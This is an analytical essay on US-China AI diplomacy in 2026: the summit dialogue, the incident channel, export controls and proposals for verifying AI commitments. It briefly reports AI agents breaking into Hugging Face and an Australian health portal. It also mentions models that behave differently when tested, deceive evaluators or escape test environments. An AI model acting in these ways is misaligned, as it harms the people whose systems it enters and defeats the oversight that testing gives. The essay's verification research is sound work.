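Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published its account of the results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American wording in the table comes from quotations and summaries in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and from a partial reprint,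 Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
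| Channel for incidents | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | Agreed, with no definition of an incident |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump called for talks that included Russia | No mention |
| Iran | It can never have a nuclear weapon | It should honour its commitment not to develop one |

On AI, the two accounts differ only in the name they use. Trump later claimed that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry did not use it. The accounts commit the governments to very little, because exchanging views does not require either country to change what it does.

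The difference over Iran matters more for verification. Under the American wording, Iran may not have a bomb on any terms, whereas the Chinese wording relies on a promise that Iran has already made. Governments can leave such a difference unresolved at a summit, but an inspector applying a treaty could not, because the same evidence might show a violation under one version and not the other. An AI agreement would need a single text in both languages, with exact definitions of a training run and a data centre, and the dialogue has produced no such text.

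China's silence on nuclear arms control fits its long-standing position that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals before China joins any talks. China might make the same argument about AI. The United States has five to seven times as much compute as China, so by that argument it would have to accept limits or inspections first, and it would almost certainly refuse.

The two leaders also described the purpose of the talks differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. The remarks are compatible, but Xi's leaves more room for an agreement.

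### Shenzhen

Bessent went furthest in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar summary and adds that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

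Exchanging testing methods is the closest thing the governments have discussed to the work of a joint safety laboratory. Each side could learn how the other tests whether a model can break into computers, for example. It would not learn how the other's models had performed, and it could not run the test on them itself. Even sharing methods carries a risk, because a developer who knows a test in advance can train a model to pass it. The two governments might therefore share general methods and keep their best tests secret, which would limit the value of the exchange.

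Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, added that it would not allow such regulation.

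In an interview the next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form and leaves "major" and "involved" undefined. An officer who took two seconds to approve a computer's list of targets would be involved, and an inspector could not easily show otherwise.

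On the same day, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not explain what they were or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This could be consistent with what he had said at APEC a day earlier, though it sounds like a reversal, if he objects to international regulation but not to a deal between two leaders. He has shown a good deal of confidence in such deals, telling Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

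A verifier would have to outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and an informal understanding would not bind his successor. A treaty would be more durable, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which took 16 years to approve the 1974 nuclear testing treaty.

The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the next round of the AI dialogue, which the two governments had set for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. Its outcome was still unknown in late November. Officials had not yet decided how the incident channel would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

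### How the incident channel would work

In theory, the channel starts with a company telling its government that one of its AI systems has done something dangerous. The government then decides whether the incident is serious enough to warn the other government. According to Stan, the United States proposed at the September talks that the channel cover incidents that threatened national security. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack.

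Such accidents have already happened. VOA mentions the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models, and an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government health data portal. One expert it interviewed suggested that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason to use the channel.

But every warning depends on the country that sends it. If companies detect a share d of serious incidents and report a share r of those to their government, which passes on a share s, the other country hears about

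d × r × s

of all serious incidents. With illustrative values of 80 per cent for d, 50 per cent for r and 50 per cent for s, the share is only 20 per cent. A quiet year could then mean that nothing had happened, that companies had noticed nothing, or that somebody had kept an incident secret. The other government could not tell which.

The channel and the dialogue are confidence-building measures. They may prevent misunderstandings, but they do not let either government check the other. A verifier would need the right to look for unreported incidents and would need to know what counted as a breach. The military understanding sets a kind of limit, but it also provides no way to check whether anyone respects it.

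The first two steps are weak in the United States. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law or rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. China's government has much more power over companies, but Lee and Hedlin find that it often lacks the technical knowledge to use that power.

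The gap also affects verification, because a government cannot declare training runs to inspectors if it has no power to find out about them. The United States would probably need a reporting law before it could give any inspectors a complete list of its large training runs.

### What Washington rejects

American officials have clearly opposed global governance of AI. Two days after the September summit's results became public, Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, had warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

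The United States has also acted on these statements. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC, the climate panel that Frazier prefers to CERN as a model for AI. The following month the United States voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI that can only assess evidence and publish reports. Since it opposed that panel, it seems unlikely to accept an international laboratory with powers of inspection.

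The United States has stayed in the IAEA and the OPCW, perhaps because these agencies mostly check things that Washington wants checked in other countries. The OPCW does inspect American sites, but Congress has restricted those inspections. A 1998 law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory. If Congress applied the rule on samples to AI, no copy of an American model could leave the country for testing.

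In a speech to the UN in September 2025, Trump said that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was to use AI to check compliance with a weapons treaty, and it did not offer anyone access to American AI. But it shows that the administration, despite its dislike of global governance, does not reject all international verification. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the same treaty, partly to protect commercial and military secrets.

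At a private lunch during the June 2026 G7 summit, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for an alternative, a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing. Canada supported the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitment. This account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC.

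The companies proposed the coalition, and there is little sign that Trump's government has taken it up. It resembles the early stages of Brundage's plan and has the same problem, which is that China would have no part in writing the rules. It could still help the American side prepare for a verifier if allies used it to agree on common tests, as long as nobody then presented those tests to Beijing as neutral.

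### Self-policing and a small testing centre

At home, the administration relies mainly on promises from technology companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Lee and Hedlin add that it does not require companies to report problems to regulators, sets no deadlines for reporting, and seems to leave most testing to the companies.

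External auditors could help a verifier, because companies would already have experience letting outsiders examine their work. But Beijing would have little reason to rely on the auditors' reports, especially if the companies chose and paid them. Lee and Hedlin want a government agency or an industry body to choose and pay the auditors instead. That would help reassure Americans, but not a Chinese official who suspected that the company and the agency were on the same side.

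The US government could do little checking of its own. According to Lee and Hedlin, its main testing centre, the Commerce Department's CAISSI, has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. They also cite Stanford's count of 59 notable American models released in 2025, against one British model. CAISSI's budget is about $250,000 per American model. Many of those models are probably too harmless to need a government test, and companies can lend a tester some equipment. Even so, a centre this size would struggle to test America's frontier models thoroughly, let alone help staff a laboratory that also tested China's.

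Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to review the government's role. It is working on ways for the government to receive reports of break-ins and other incidents, but Lee and Hedlin note that the force is not a regulator and that someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

### Chip controls

Export controls are probably the largest practical obstacle to a joint laboratory. The United States uses them to keep China from catching up, and it cannot do that while also joining a merged laboratory like Goldstein and Salib's "OpenSeek", which would give China half of the processing power for the world's best models.

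On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese customers from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Xi still went ahead with the meeting, and the Chinese account of it did not mention chips.

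The rule makes Singapore a less attractive host. An international laboratory there would not be an American company, so it would probably need a licence for its best chips, and a future administration could refuse one if it disliked the laboratory's findings. Trump has also threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. If he did so, a joint laboratory anywhere outside the United States might be unable to rent computing power from the largest American suppliers.

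American policy on chip sales to China is less settled. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" but could accept selling none, although China would then make its own. He had told Fox News that week that Nvidia's better Blackwell chips might be available to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured chip sales, while Bessent has been more hawkish.

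This policy would allow a laboratory that developed verification tools on old chips, but not a frontier laboratory. Washington might also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese consent to inspections, but that offer would be worth less each year. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own industry, although he thought that industry was probably many years behind.

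China has also shown how it might react to monitoring devices inside American chips. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The suspicion may have been partly an excuse to favour Chinese manufacturers, but Beijing could use the same excuse if a joint inspectorate proposed a similar device.

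An espionage scandal has added to the mistrust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the autumn of 2026 over a relationship with a Chinese woman whom some accuse of being a spy. Bessent said the subject did not come up between Trump and Xi. An earlier scandal ended the exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories in 1999, so the continuation of the AI talks is a modestly good sign, though they involve far less contact between scientists than a joint laboratory would.

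### What Beijing supports

China is much friendlier than the United States to international bodies for AI, at least in its public statements. On 28 September a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington meant China had adopted the narrower American approach. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Beijing evidently sees the bilateral talks as an addition to the UN's work.

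This preference suits China's interests, because China would have more influence over an AI body connected to the UN than over one that grew out of the G7 or the network of government institutes that test AI. China has a veto in the Security Council, and many developing countries side with it on technology in the General Assembly, where every country has one vote. It is not a member of the G7 and did not help found the network of institutes.

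China has also built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. The reporter who questioned Guo in September 2026 described it as recently founded. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

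Beijing has presented the organisation mainly as a way to share technology and help poorer countries use AI. This could be valuable to its members, and it gives them a reason to join that an inspectorate lacks. But it would not work as a neutral verifier, because Washington would distrust an organisation founded by China, based in Shanghai and filled with China's partners, much as Beijing would distrust a body of NATO members.

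China's official proposals for governing AI come close to supporting an international regulator but do not propose letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI and called for a testing system based on levels of risk. It also stressed national sovereignty and criticised the use of technological monopolies to restrict supplies to other countries. Beijing does not appear to have endorsed an "IAEA for AI" with inspection powers since then.

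China's record in other negotiations gives a better idea of its views on foreign inspection. In the 1996 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, China opposed letting a country's own intelligence trigger an inspection, because the United States had by far the best satellites and spies. The final treaty allows evidence from satellites and other lawful national means, but in return China won a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the governing council must approve each on-site inspection. China was prepared to accept foreign inspectors if enough countries had agreed to send them. Its later dispute over Fukushima was also about who controlled the evidence.

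### China's rules at home

China regulates AI companies more strictly than the United States does. Since 2023, developers there have had to pass a security assessment before offering many public generative AI services. Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has more recently required safety tests, controls on how models behave, ways of tracing models, and protection against loss of control. Officials from the regulator and the state planning commission have also visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

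These discussions bear on what Bessent said in May about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, because several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Lee and Hedlin describe a possible compromise proposed by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia. Developers could publish harmless models in full, but they would release riskier ones in stages or keep their weights private, and hold back the most dangerous until a review. If Beijing adopted something similar, outsiders could partly check compliance without an inspection, because they would notice if a company published weights that it was supposed to keep private. They would have no such evidence about the models that a company kept to itself.

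China has no single organisation like the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Several ministries and commissions share responsibility for AI, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. A joint laboratory would therefore have trouble finding a Chinese partner with both the skill to examine a model and the authority to obtain it. The American partner would have some of the skill but, under present law, little authority. Each government could fix its own shortcomings without an agreement with the other, and would benefit from better testing even if the laboratory never opened.

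### What each would probably demand

Neither government has set out terms for a joint laboratory. The positions described below are inferred from their conduct, and a new president or a serious accident could change them.

The United States would probably insist on a direct agreement with China, or on a small group of countries, and would refuse to place the laboratory under the UN. It would want to approve any new power for the laboratory. Following its practice with chemical weapons, it would try to keep copies of American models on American soil and reserve a right to refuse inspections on grounds of national security. China would then demand the same right, and each country could keep inspectors out of the data centres that most worried the other. The United States would probably also keep its chip controls in place and expect the laboratory to use older hardware.

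China would probably want some connection with the UN, equal standing with the United States even if their compute differed, and relief from export controls. It would object to any inspection based only on American intelligence, and might ask for a vote before each inspection. It would also want to test samples and devices itself, and would prefer a laboratory that reported measurements to one that declared a country guilty.

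Some of these demands are compatible. Both governments have said that humans should stay in control of AI and that they want warning of serious incidents, and both could accept a body that published measurements without setting rules. A bilateral agency that sent the UN an annual report but took no orders from it might also settle the argument about the UN. ABACC, the joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, similarly works alongside the IAEA.

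The demands over chips and national security look much harder to reconcile. China is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors while the United States is trying to keep it from getting the chips to fill them, and Washington is unlikely to relax its export controls before it can see what China does with the chips. Each could move in small steps, for example by exchanging a few export licences for visits to the sites that receive the chips. A laboratory that compares testing methods on old hardware would be least affected by this problem, and Bessent's proposed exchange of best practices could lead to one. As of late November, he had said only that he expected the exchange to happen.

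## What experts in both countries think possible

Researchers have gone further on verification than their governments have. On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Shih and colleagues published a paper on how China and the United States might check commitments about frontier AI. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, Chinese scholars of international relations, and Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who has studied how rivals share nuclear safety technology. It is on the website of the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together.

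Shih and colleagues consider how to turn a broad goal into a claim that somebody can check. Both governments say they want humans to stay in control of AI, for example, but that gives an inspector nothing to look for. If a country declared that a particular data centre had trained no model with more than 10^26 operations since January, the inspector would know which records to request. But a developer could respect that limit and still lose control of a smaller model, so two governments could agree on the goal and still argue for years about which claims to check.

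The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. Sending an inspector is an example of oversight, re-running a computation is an example of proof, and tapping a data centre's cables is an example of infrastructure-based verification. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different ways. A host can mislead an inspector, a proof about declared chips does not cover hidden ones, and trusting a tap requires trusting the people who made it.

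For now, Shih and colleagues want more research and testing, and discussions with officials and companies. The paper's summary does not propose an inspectorate or a joint laboratory, possibly because many of the methods are immature. Another possible reason is that Chinese academics have little freedom to call for inspections that Beijing has not endorsed, so a joint paper will tend to propose only what everyone involved can safely support.

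The paper is good evidence that specialists from both countries can agree on what the problem is, but much weaker evidence of what either government would accept, since people who volunteer to write about cooperation usually favour it already.

### Which research rivals could share

An earlier paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), compares the dangers of cooperation in four areas of safety research that the United States and China might share. Two of its 22 authors, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the November 2026 paper, so the two papers are not independent opinions. None of the 22 gave a Chinese affiliation.

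Rivals have shared sensitive technology before when both gained from it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. A power meter for data centres might meet both conditions, but a tool that depended on the inner workings of Nvidia's latest chip probably would not.

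Bucknall and colleagues judge each area by four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create opportunities for sabotage. The table gives their main worry in each area and their overall judgement, which compares the areas and is not a forecast.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Hidden back doors, and exposure of how a data centre is protected | Less difficult |
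| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend standards to suit their own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | A shared research cluster | Partners misuse it or tamper with it | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computers | Testers reveal ways to get more out of a model | More difficult |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it mostly confirms what somebody has already declared. Proving how much computation a training run used does not teach anyone to train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. The treaty limited how sharp the cameras could be, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. The United States and Russia both later left for reasons other than the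 cameras. The United States withdrew in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia followed in 2021.

The most serious danger in joint work on verification is a back door, a flaw that an engineer could hide in a jointly designed device so that one country could later pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people who find flaws, which would let engineers outside both governments look for tampering.

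They also discuss a shared computing cluster, which they compare with CERN and the International Space Station. Members could test monitoring equipment on the cluster and would be more likely to notice if one of them used it to get ahead of the others. But the chips that run safety experiments can also train harmful models, and a member could do its most sensitive work at home, outside the cluster's monitoring.

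The ranking supports a smaller laboratory than most "CERN for AI" plans envisage. Designing verification tools and writing protocols is the easier work, and it needs meetings and modest equipment. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals would find it hardest to cooperate on a shared computing cluster and joint tests of powerful models, the activities that would make the laboratory most like CERN. A cautious start would be a joint research programme with no large cluster of its own.

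Testing is riskier than it sounds because a good test can show how to improve a model. The instruction to "think step by step" raised language models' scores on many tasks, and developers now build it into some reasoning models. A tester from either country who learned how the other brings out a model's hidden abilities could use the same technique on models at home. Sharing the software that runs tests is safer than sharing the tests themselves. Bessent's planned exchange of best practices could therefore be fairly harmless or quite sensitive, depending on how much detail officials share.

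Bucknall and colleagues conclude that joint verification research is among the less risky options for cooperation. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation or the chance that politicians would approve it, so a government could agree with their conclusion and still decide the research isn't worth doing.

### A Chinese argument for checks before trust

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), makes the clearest Chinese case for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that the two countries are wrong to try to rebuild trust before they cooperate. During the Cold War, seismic stations, satellites and inspections let each superpower rely less on the other's good intentions.

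Dong's criticism of American safety work starts with Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected institutions. American institutions had written most of the standards for judging it, and Dong thinks access followed political alliances more closely than safety records. Beijing sees tests built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Washington is hardly reassured by a promise of safety that no outsider has verified.

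The evidence from Mythos is ambiguous. A company would give a model that can break into computers to friendly institutions first whether it was worried about the model or helping its government keep a rival behind. Dong accepts that the risks are real and says that the two purposes are hard to tell apart. This ambiguity may be enough to damage a verifier, because Beijing can refuse to accept a test without proving bad faith.

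Dong wants outsiders to test models before release, using methods that others can repeat. After release, records that nobody could alter undetected would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove some of this without revealing the model's weights. Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to demand.

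Such a scheme would partly answer the complaint about American standards, because Chinese scientists would help write the tests. But Dong does not say which institution should run the tests or whether Beijing would let that institution's staff into Chinese data centres. Dong also concedes that governments would keep disputing red lines and test data, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Verification would therefore have to be jointly designed, continuous and independent.

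Chinese rules and guidance do not yet give an independent evaluator the right to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that regulators may inspect training data and algorithms when a company serves the Chinese public. In non-binding guidance, a national standards committee also asks developers to test for safety during training, and warns of models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. American law does not require access for independent evaluators during development either, so Dong's proposal would need changes in both countries.

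### Other Chinese views

Dong belongs to a group that has talked to Americans for years. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records 14 meetings between the centre and the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The report collects essays by Dong, Lu Chuanying and others on subjects from AI safety to military uses. Xiao Qian, who wrote the essay on safety, argued again in an article published by CISS in September that both governments should move quickly and with a clear purpose.

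These experts are a small group, and some of them appear in several of the publications that favour cooperation. Their agreement should therefore count for less than it would if each publication came from different people. They also had years to learn how to talk to each other, and new inspectors would not have that time.

Even in this circle, many proposals stop well short of verification. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes recommendations by two participants in the dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a military hotline and a ban on attacks that AI launches by itself against those systems. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control",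 so that the countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. These rules would be useful, but the recommendations include no inspectors to check compliance, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

Chinese sceptics mostly worry about what the United States might do in the name of safety. China has argued that AI safety should not be a pretext for technological barriers, and Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing safety with a geopolitical blockade. Beijing could hold this objection and still accept a verifier, but it would be hostile to any limit that kept Chinese developers below the American level.

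Western accounts can also make Chinese opinion look more uniform than it is. Samm Sacks, of the American think tank New America, criticises the claim that China cares only about protecting the Communist Party. Sacks writes that censorship is central to Chinese regulation, but a September 2026 report linked to the internet regulator also covered attacks on infrastructure and loss of control over superintelligence. The report called for monitoring and pre-release testing.

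The only sizeable survey here polled students. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* collected 1,028 valid responses through private online forums at Peking University and Tsinghua, split almost evenly between the two. It asked whether respondents would support a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems; 43 per cent disagreed, 35 per cent agreed and 21 per cent were neutral or unsure. According to the Jamestown Foundation, 58 to 61 per cent of Americans had supported a pause in a YouGov poll.

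The students chose to reply and were much better educated than the average American respondent, so the two results do not fairly compare the countries. The survey dates from about 2024, before most of the recent accidents with AI agents, and it did not mention verification. It still suggests that a treaty to halt development would have met resistance among people likely to work in Chinese laboratories and ministries.

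Even if China's leaders signed an agreement, its regulators might be unable to carry it out. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that they can lack the independence, power or incentives to apply national law consistently, let alone an international treaty. It suggests civil nuclear power as a more hopeful precedent. IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies, both inside ministries led by the Party, so a state without independent regulators can still accommodate international inspection. But China chose which plants to offer for inspection, as recognised nuclear-weapon states may do. An AI treaty that let each country choose which of its data centres were inspected would detect very few violations.

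### How much former officials expect

People who have negotiated with China tend to expect less than people who discuss AI safety with Chinese researchers. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel polled both groups before the September summit. The first were experts who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump and Biden. The second worked on AI safety in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts.

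Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked veterans of official talks and a group from unofficial (Track II) talks to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that talks could make meaningful progress, and on its value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The veterans rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the problems more urgent.

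Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but disagreed mainly about whether it would work. Selection probably explains part of the gap, since experts who expect nothing from unofficial talks are unlikely to spend years attending them. The former officials may also have become too pessimistic after watching so many talks fail, or may know less about what new verification tools can do. Progress in talks is much easier to achieve than a treaty, so if the former officials doubted that talks on ten of the twelve topics would get anywhere, they would presumably consider a joint laboratory with powers of inspection even less likely.

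Topics that scored well on both feasibility and value included the help AI might give people making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the danger from non-state actors more generally. Both governments want to prevent these things, and experts can discuss them without either country first giving up an advantage over the other. A limit on frontier training would directly affect the competition between the two countries, so Kimmel is sceptical of "Plan A", a scenario in which they declare their compute and pause training by 2029. China has been trying to match the American nuclear arsenal instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel expects it to behave similarly over AI.

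Several other specialists take about the same view. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), also thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress at home without a joint commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted the talks to build a common understanding of harms and countermeasures before anyone negotiated specific outcomes.

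Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by Brookings, goes further and proposes agreements that put some constraints on China's development of AI and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Brookings replies that this would turn a dialogue about reducing risk into an arms control negotiation. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a mechanism for managing crises instead. Of these proposals, McGuire's most needs a verifier. But as worded, it would restrain China more than the United States, which would revive the problem of unequal treatment before inspections began.

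Even managing crises might be difficult. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote in War on the Rocks that Chinese officials would not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, according to AsiaOne. She explained that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

A verifier would run into the same habit of waiting for permission from superiors. Suppose a treaty gave a host 48 hours to let inspectors re-run suspicious work. A Chinese manager might miss the deadline while waiting for approval from Beijing, and Americans would probably assume that the manager was hiding something. The treaty could have each government approve certain inspections in advance, so that local officials wouldn't have to ask.

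The choice of negotiators matters too. In Geneva in 2024, China's foreign-policy officials met American technical experts, according to another article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A joint research programme would at least bring together specialists in the same subject from both countries, though their governments would still have to decide what to do about chips.

### Trust, interest and proof

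George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group disagrees with Dong. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he said of the September talks that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is closer to Dong. She thinks a workable pact could set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without requiring the two countries to trust each other.

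The 1988 nuclear experiment supports Dong and Wagman because it went ahead despite much suspicion, although both governments already wanted a treaty. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) similarly says that Brookings' long dialogue with Tsinghua has lasted because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

The United States and China could start an international AI laboratory before they trusted each other, if both wanted something it could offer. Their most plausible shared interest is preventing accidents and attacks by third parties. That interest would justify joint research on tests and monitoring, but it would not be enough to persuade either government to open its military data centres.

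### From narrow bans to speed limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for slower frontier development. He describes possible international agreements as a ladder, from narrow bans at the bottom to speed limits on AI development at the top. This approach is attractive because governments could gain experience with an easy agreement before attempting a harder one.

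However, the agreements that are easiest to sign are not always the easiest to verify. The 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons required both countries to give up little, but inspectors would find it very hard to check. They could check much of a cap on the size of training runs, though the two countries would have to give up far more to accept one. Signing the easiest agreements first might therefore give the countries some years of unverified promises before they had any practice in inspection. It would help to add a less important agreement that inspectors could easily check, such as a declaration of how many chips a few chosen data centres contain.

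A speed limit would be hard to verify because AI improves through better methods as well as more computation. As a rough approximation,

growth in effective compute = growth in computation × growth in efficiency.

Suppose an agreement allowed effective compute to double each year. If better methods reduced the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation used in training runs would have to shrink by a third every year (2 ÷ 3 is about 0.67). Inspectors could measure the computation, but to estimate the efficiency they would need to know each company's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Without that knowledge, the two countries would have to agree on a figure for efficiency and revise it periodically. A country with unusually good methods could then exceed the limit on effective compute without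 breaking the agreement.

Equal speed limits would also preserve the American lead. If the United States starts with six times as much computing power as China and both grow at the same rate, it will still have six times as much at the end. Amodei would probably regard that as an advantage, because The Straits Times quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. China could more easily accept a limit that applied only above a certain size, because its developers could keep growing until they reached that size. But Washington would then be agreeing to lose its lead.

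Some Americans nevertheless want the two governments to prepare for limits on the speed of AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that control over AI requires time more than chips or money. It wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on the subject in September, but neither government's account of the summit mentioned slowing down.

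IFP's recommendations are more modest than the letter's. It wants Washington to use the dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the technical capacity for verification. The aim is to keep an agreement possible in case the governments later want one, so even people who think a treaty is unlikely could support the work. The work would cost very little compared with a frontier data centre.

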